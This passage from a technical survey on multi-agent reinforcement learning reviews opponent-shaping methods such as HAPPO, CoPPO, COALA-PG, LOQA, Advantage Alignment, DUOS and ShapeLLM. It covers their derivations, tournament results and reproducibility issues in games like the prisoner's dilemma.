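A simpler way to avoid clashes is for agents to update one at a time. Neither agent has to predict anything, because the second responds to a change the first has already made. In the game where two numbers should add up to 1, with a step size of ½, agent 1 moves from 0 to 1, and agent 2 then doesn't move because the total is already right. With a step size of 0.4, taking turns leaves 4% of the error after one round, less than any method in the earlier table.

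*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns this idea into two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, which build on trust regions and PPO. The team collects one batch of data, and the algorithm puts the agents in a random order. The first agent updates using the ordinary team advantage. Agent $m$ uses

$$\Big(\prod_{l<m}\frac{\pi^l_{\text{new}}(a^l\mid s)}{\pi^l_{\text{old}}(a^l\mid s)}\Big)\,A^{\text{team}}(s,a),$$

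which reweights the old data to reflect the updates already made.

With exact advantages and a large enough penalty on policy changes, the team return never falls. The guaranteed improvement is a sum with one term per agent, and an agent can always make its own term zero by keeping its old policy. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that both algorithms belong to a broader family whose theoretical guarantees apply directly to the objectives the algorithms optimise.

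With sampled data, agents late in the order can get very noisy estimates. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) give an example of a team that earns 1 if at least half its agents choose a certain action and loses 1 otherwise. All the agents learn to favour that action, so their ratios compound. The mean squared ratio for agent $m$ is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, which is 328 for the seventeenth agent. When Le and Ta trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid divided among 17 agents, the variance of the advantage estimate reached a million.

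Their remedy, clip-HAPPO, limits these swings by clipping and outperformed the other methods in most of their tests. Alternatively, each agent can see the actions of those before it. This removes the need for the product of ratios, but the agents then can't act independently.

### Coordinating the size of each step

Agents can also update simultaneously while adjusting to one another's progress. In *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (CoPPO; Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021), each agent makes several passes over the same batch and multiplies its own ratio by its teammates' current ratios. The resulting objective is close to K-MAPPO's, but CoPPO doesn't return to the original parameters to calculate a new level.

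When PPO clips a joint ratio, teammates' updates can leave agent $i$ little room for its own. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and the teammates' ratios already multiply to 1.19. Agent $i$ can then make a good action less than 1% more likely before clipping stops its update. Wu and colleagues therefore clip the teammates' product first, to a narrower range. If that range ends at 1.1, agent $i$ can still raise the action's probability by 9%.

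CoPPO was tested in a game with four agents and nine actions. The team earns 50 if all four choose the same action, loses 50 if exactly three do, and loses 40 otherwise. When the agents have nearly settled on an action and one deviates, the other three should not abandon it. CoPPO made the other three agents' updates smaller in this situation and earned clearly more than three other methods, including MAPPO, over 100 runs. In StarCraft II, it did better than MAPPO on several hard maps, though the paper's abstract describes the two as competitive.

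The most informative test varied the inner clipping range, which limits how much an agent accounts for its teammates' changes. An agent would ignore those changes if the range were zero and account for them fully if there were no inner clipping. An intermediate range worked best, which suggests that adjusting for teammates helps until the noise outweighs the benefit.

### Does the shaping term add anything?

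None of these experiments isolates a benefit from shaping in a team. K-level updates, HAPPO and CoPPO don't use shaping. The hierarchical version of OffPA2 includes it in the leader's update, but Bighashdel and colleagues didn't test the hierarchy without it, so their gains could come from the follower responding to the leader's actual change.

In the left-or-right game, that response is enough by itself, and the leader doesn't need to anticipate anything. If agent 2 takes a naive step and agent 1 then takes a naive step against agent 2's new policy, the agents end up on the same side from almost any starting point, whatever the step size.

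Kim and colleagues came closest to a direct test with a two-legged running robot, and found that accounting for the teammate's learning made little difference. A more decisive experiment would be to put a stop-gradient around the leader's prediction in OffPA2 and then retune the anticipated step, because doubling that step would, to first order, exactly replace the shaping term that the stop-gradient removes.

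## Can an agent shape others' learning without second derivatives?

LOLA needs mixed second derivatives because it differentiates a formula for the opponent's next learning step. An agent that can watch its opponents learn doesn't need that formula. It can work by trial and error, varying its own behaviour, observing how the opponents' later behaviour changes, and reinforcing whatever raised its return. This requires only first derivatives of its own policy. Other methods replace the learning step with a simpler assumption about how an opponent responds to incentives.

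### A learning history as one long episode

M-FOS, the method that learned to extort naive learners, treats the opponent's whole learning history as a single game. Each move is a choice of policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. The opponent updates between moves, so its learning rule is part of the game's dynamics. Lu and colleagues could therefore train M-FOS with an ordinary policy gradient or evolutionary search. But choosing a whole policy as a move is practical only when the policy is small, like the five probabilities of a memory-one player.

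COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), by Meulemans and colleagues, removes the separate choice of policy. A single recurrent network chooses ordinary actions and keeps its memory across all episodes with a given opponent, so it can detect how the opponent is changing. The opponent plays $B$ parallel games with agent 1 and updates its policy on that batch at the end of each episode.

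The second derivatives disappear because agent 1's policy affects the opponent's update only through the games they have played. Once those games are fixed, the update is a fixed calculation. Like the environment's own probabilities, it contributes nothing when one differentiates the log-probability of the whole history with respect to $\theta^1$. Only agent 1's own scores remain:

$$\nabla_1\bar J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l}\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^b_l\mid h^b_l)\,\frac1B\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{l'=l}^{e(l)}r^b_{l'}}_{\text{this game}}+\underbrace{\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\sum_{l'>e(l)}r^{b'}_{l'}}_{\text{all games, later episodes}}\Big)\Big].$$

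Here $h^b_l$ is the history of game $b$ up to step $l$, with steps counted across episodes, and $e(l)$ is the last step of the current episode. Until that episode ends, an action can affect only its own game. After the opponent has updated, the action can affect all $B$ games, so it gets credit for the later rewards in all of them.

This derivation works only if the opponent learns from samples. If the opponent followed its exact expected gradient, its update would depend directly on $\theta^1$, and the formula would omit that dependence. Modelling the step as random also changes the objective, so that COALA-PG averages over the noisy steps a real opponent might take. LOLA-DiCE is biased by noise in the predicted step because its objective uses the opponent's exact step.

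The estimate is unbiased because it is the standard policy gradient for one large single-agent problem. The proof requires the opponent's learning rule to stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the agents trained with PPO, whose clipping and repeated passes over the same data introduced some bias into their updates.

### Why the batch size matters

When an opponent averages its update over $B$ games, each of agent 1's actions has only $1/B$ of the influence on that update. The formula compensates by also dividing the current episode's rewards by $B$. M-FOS's policy gradient, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its published code, omits this division. With $B=16$, as in their prisoner's dilemma experiments, it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to the benefits of shaping.

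Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the COALA-PG and M-FOS formulas, in a population where three quarters of the opponents were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners, although they weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. With the M-FOS formula, the whole group defected. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation from M-FOS with small policies and exact returns, so the failure is a problem with this estimator, not with the idea of a meta-game.

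When Meulemans and colleagues paired COALA-PG with M-FOS, COALA-PG led M-FOS to cooperate as well. The average rewards were 0.850 and 0.853 per round, on a scale where mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1.

They also tested CleanUp-lite, a small grid game where apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. Agents can harvest, clean, or "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive opponents to clean more and zap less. The naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods. When playing each other, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly.

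Cooperation required naive learners. A population of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection, both in the neural-network experiments and in a version with exact gradients. Against a naive learner, a learning-aware agent learns that rewarding cooperation increases its own return, which leads it to extortion. When two extortionists meet, each has an incentive to cooperate more. Without naive learners, no agent visibly learns during a game, so an agent that always defects never discovers that a different policy would have changed another agent's behaviour.

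COALA-PG is also closely related to LOLA-DiCE. Suppose agent 1 remembers only the current episode, and each naive learner it trains against starts from the real opponent's current parameters. COALA-PG then estimates the gradient of agent 1's total return over the opponent's next $M$ sampled steps, whereas LOLA-DiCE uses only the return after $M$ exact steps. The larger difference is that LOLA-DiCE calculates the effect of a policy change from a model of the opponent, while COALA-PG has to estimate it from the results of play. Based on COALA-PG's published settings, its prisoner's dilemma training took about 1.2 billion rounds.

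### Changing what the opponent's actions are worth

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) avoids both the learning step and the long history. It assumes that the opponent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value to the opponent, $\exp Q^2(s,b)$. Agent 1 can't change the opponent's parameters, but it can change these values through its own responses. If agent 1 defects more often after the opponent defects, defection becomes less valuable to the opponent, so the modelled probability that the opponent defects falls.

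For the action $b_t$ that the opponent actually took, LOQA replaces the critic's estimate with a sampled return, $\hat Q^2$, that agent 1 can differentiate. This gives a modelled policy $\hat\pi^2$ and the update direction

$$\sum_tA^1_t\,\nabla_1\big(\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)+\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big).$$

In an ordinary actor-critic, the second term would be zero because the opponent's policy doesn't contain $\theta^1$. Here, that term shapes the opponent's learning. Its derivative consists of the opponent's rewards multiplied by agent 1's scores, so it doesn't include the opponent's scores or parameters.

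The assumption about values plays the same role as LOLA's assumed step size, and it can be wrong in a similar way. If one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, the model predicts that the opponent will choose it 73% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the game, but it raises that figure to 99.995%, where a further change in value has almost no effect on the predicted policy. The units of reward therefore affect how easy the opponent seems to shape.

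In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one GPU. Longer training could spoil this policy, because two agents that always cooperate get no practice at retaliating. In the Coin Game, trained copies of LOQA earned about 0.3 per step when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA lost 0.05 per step, slightly more than POLA's 0.03, but it trained in two hours while POLA took eight.

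Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the same idea to a modified advantage. When one expands LOQA's shaping term, each of agent 1's actions gets credit for what it does to the value of the opponent's earlier actions. Collecting these credits gives

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+c\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the shaping. Agent 1 uses $A^*$ in place of its usual advantage in an otherwise ordinary update. If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, the bracket is positive, and actions that help the opponent become more likely. If it has gone badly, actions that hurt the opponent do.

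This builds reciprocity directly into the update. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, regardless of earlier moves. The modified advantage of cooperating over defecting is then, on average, $-1+2c\gamma$ after the opponent cooperates and $-1-2c\gamma$ after it defects. Agent 1 therefore learns to return cooperation if $c$ exceeds the familiar threshold of $1/(2\gamma)$, or about 0.52, and to punish defection at any strength $c$.

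The Advantage Alignment paper reports cooperation and resistance to exploitation in several social dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had trouble reproducing the prisoner's dilemma results of both Advantage Alignment and LOQA. LOQA's reported policy appeared in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment has no released code for that experiment, and its paper doesn't give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with two sets of payoffs. All six runs failed to reproduce the result. These runs are too few to refute either method, especially in the Coin Game, where Lee and colleagues didn't retest them, but they suggest that both methods are sensitive to details the papers leave out.

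### Opponents that adapt within a game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without any method designed for shaping. Their agents are recurrent networks that see the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one players with random cooperation probabilities. The agent isn't told which type it is facing, so it must infer from the first rounds how its partner behaves and then respond well. It does this through in-context learning, which means that its behaviour adapts during the game while its weights stay the same.

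An agent can shape a partner that adapts during a game while that game is still being played. An ordinary policy gradient already accounts for this effect, because the partner's adaptation and its consequences occur within a single episode. Both a standard actor-critic and a new method that plans with a learned model of the game led to cooperation.

In a control experiment, Weis and colleagues removed the random players, and the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened in another control, when they told each agent what kind of partner it faced and, for random players, their exact probabilities. The extra information made the outcome worse, presumably because an agent that knows its partner has no reason to adapt during the game, so its partner has nothing to shape.

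Weis and colleagues also reproduced the path through extortion to cooperation one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against random players and froze its weights. A second agent, trained against the frozen one, learned to extort it. Two such extortionists, trained against each other, then moved towards cooperation. With the planning method this worked reliably over ten runs, but with the actor-critic some pairs later collapsed into defection.

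The method needs no information about the opponent beyond what happens in play, but it gives the designer little control over the result. Whether agents cooperate depends on the mix of partners they train with, and the experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma.

### Learning the update rule itself

In the methods so far, a person wrote the learning rule or a network's memory took its place. DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), by Lee and colleagues, instead learns an explicit rule for changing a policy. The rule is a small neural network, separate from the policy that it trains. After each 20-round match, it receives nine numbers for each of the five states of a memory-one game:

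- a five-number code for the state, and the share of rounds spent there
- how often the opponent chose the first action there
- the agent's own probability of that action, and its average reward there

It also receives the agent's own payoff matrix and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It outputs a change in the log-odds of the agent's action in each state. When the agent uses the finished rule, it has no access to the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards.

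To train the rule, Lee and colleagues simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, in which each agent starts from a random policy and updates after every match. Differentiating through all those updates would be unrolling, with the instability described earlier, and here the chain would also run through the opponent's learning. They add random noise to the rule's output instead, and reinforce the noise that happened to help. If $\psi$ holds the rule's parameters, $y_k$ is its output after match $k$ and $\tilde y_k$ is the noisy version that the agent applies, the contribution to the meta-gradient is

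$$(G_k-b_k)\,\nabla_\psi\log\mathcal N(\tilde y_k;\,y_k,\sigma^2I)=(G_k-b_k)\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial\psi}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\tilde y_k-y_k}{\sigma^2}.$$

$G_k$ is the weighted return from later matches. The baseline $b_k$ is the average result of three other lifetimes with the same starting policies. This likelihood-ratio estimate requires differentiating the rule, but not the game or either agent's updates. COALA-PG relies on the randomness of play, while DUOS adds its own randomness, so DUOS can also train against learners that take exact gradient steps.

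DUOS trained against naive learners, players that nearly always cooperate or defect, and copies of itself. In later rounds of training, Lee and colleagues added opponents trained specifically to exploit the current rule. In matching pennies, this cut a newly trained exploiter's winnings from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. The effect in the prisoner's dilemma was too small to distinguish from chance.

### DUOS against LOLA-type methods

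Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in round-robin tournaments, with 50 matches per pairing and an update after each match. LOLA and POLA had to fit a model of the opponent's policy to its observed actions. SHAPER, like COALA-PG, keeps one recurrent network running across episodes, but trains it with evolutionary search. The table gives each method's average reward per round against all the other entrants and leaves out three methods that did not enter all four games.

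| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3.60 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 |
| Naive | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 |

In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Its normalised average over the four games was 0.85, ahead of LOLA and SHAPER at 0.64. But normalising sets the worst entrant in each game to 0 and the best to 1, which exaggerates small differences. In Chicken, where all the scores lay between 1.34 and 1.56, normalising turned DUOS's lead of 0.18 over M-FOS into 0.83.

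The prisoner's dilemma result is more solid. DUOS earned 3.96 per round against the naive learner, which earned 0.90. Without that pairing, DUOS still comes first, though its lead over LOLA shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.10. It lost narrowly to LOLA head to head, 2.58 to 2.76.

By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the same lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in 14% of rounds. The cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time, which is good evidence of shaping.

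Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds. In training against copies, each agent received credit for the pair's average return, which makes this result less surprising. Training this way makes sense for copies that share a rule, but the result doesn't show that two separately designed, self-interested rules would reach the same outcome.

In the Coin Game, DUOS's rule can only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step, and it learned to leave that step almost unchanged. DUOS therefore behaved like a naive learner. It ranked third of five methods, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. The comparison did not include LOLA or POLA.

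The tournament is also weak evidence about COALA-PG, which came last in the prisoner's dilemma with 1.54. No code was available, and Lee and colleagues' reconstruction reproduced the result against naive learners but not the cooperation in mixed populations, so they entered a version trained only to exploit naive learners. SHAPER also fell slightly short of its reproduction target in this game, at 2.97 against 3.15, so the comparison may understate SHAPER's performance.

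### Language models that learn from each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the long-episode approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players in their experiments are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The prompt describes the game and the last round, and the model answers with a single token for its action. The naive player trains with PPO after each 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after five such episodes, and its prompt also includes counts of each past outcome. These counts replace SHAPER's recurrent memory.

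| Reward per round | Two naive players | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The results in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed when the opponent began with a cooperation rate near 75%, 50% or 25%. In another version, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome. All runs then ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive player earned 2.86 instead of 1.

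The naive model does worse against the shaper than it would with a simple fixed strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 0.10, although always defecting would earn it at least 1. In matching pennies, it loses nearly every round, although choosing at random would break even, so its play must be very predictable. The most likely explanation is that it had almost stopped trying other actions, and so had no experience from which to learn better ones. These experiments show that a shaper can exploit a language model trained in this way, but a learner that explored more might be much harder to exploit. The experiments also cover only one small model, and the players could not talk or negotiate.

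### When explicit derivatives are worth keeping

The methods differ most in what they need to know about the other agent:

| | During training | In use | What replaces the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-DiCE | Opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule | The same, since it keeps learning | Nothing |
| M-FOS | Real or simulated learners, and their policies in matrix games | Opponent's latest policy in matrix games; both agents' rewards in the Coin Game | Trial and error over whole policies |
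| COALA-PG | Learners that update on batches of games | Its own history of play | Trial and error over learning histories |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Opponent's actions and rewards, or estimates of its values | Nothing more, unless the agent keeps learning | An assumed response to changed values |
| In-context inference | A varied pool of partners | The current game's history | Partners that adapt during play |
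| DUOS | Both agents' policies, to calculate returns | Its own payoffs and the observed play | Random changes to its own updates |
| ShapeLLM | A model that trains between episodes | Past joint actions | Trial and error over learning histories |

Most of these methods need information about opponents during training, when a designer can simulate as many as necessary, rather than during use. The agent's performance then depends on how closely the simulated learners resemble the ones it will meet.

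Meulemans and colleagues accept that explicit derivatives are better when an accurate model of the other learner is available. The two-number example, in which agent 2's number follows agent 1's, shows roughly how much better. With a step size of 0.1, the shaping term is exactly 0.1, and an agent with the right model gets it from one calculation. Suppose an agent without a model varies $x$ at random with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its returns also vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 1. Each trial then gives an estimate of the shaping term with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the agent needs about 1,100 trials to reduce the standard error to 0.1, the size of the term itself.

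A designer who trains all the agents in one simulator already has a model of how they learn, and gains little by giving it up. If an agent faces a real opponent and its model of that opponent is wrong, collecting more samples makes its estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error. This happened to LOLA when its model parameterized the opponent's policy differently from the way the opponent did.
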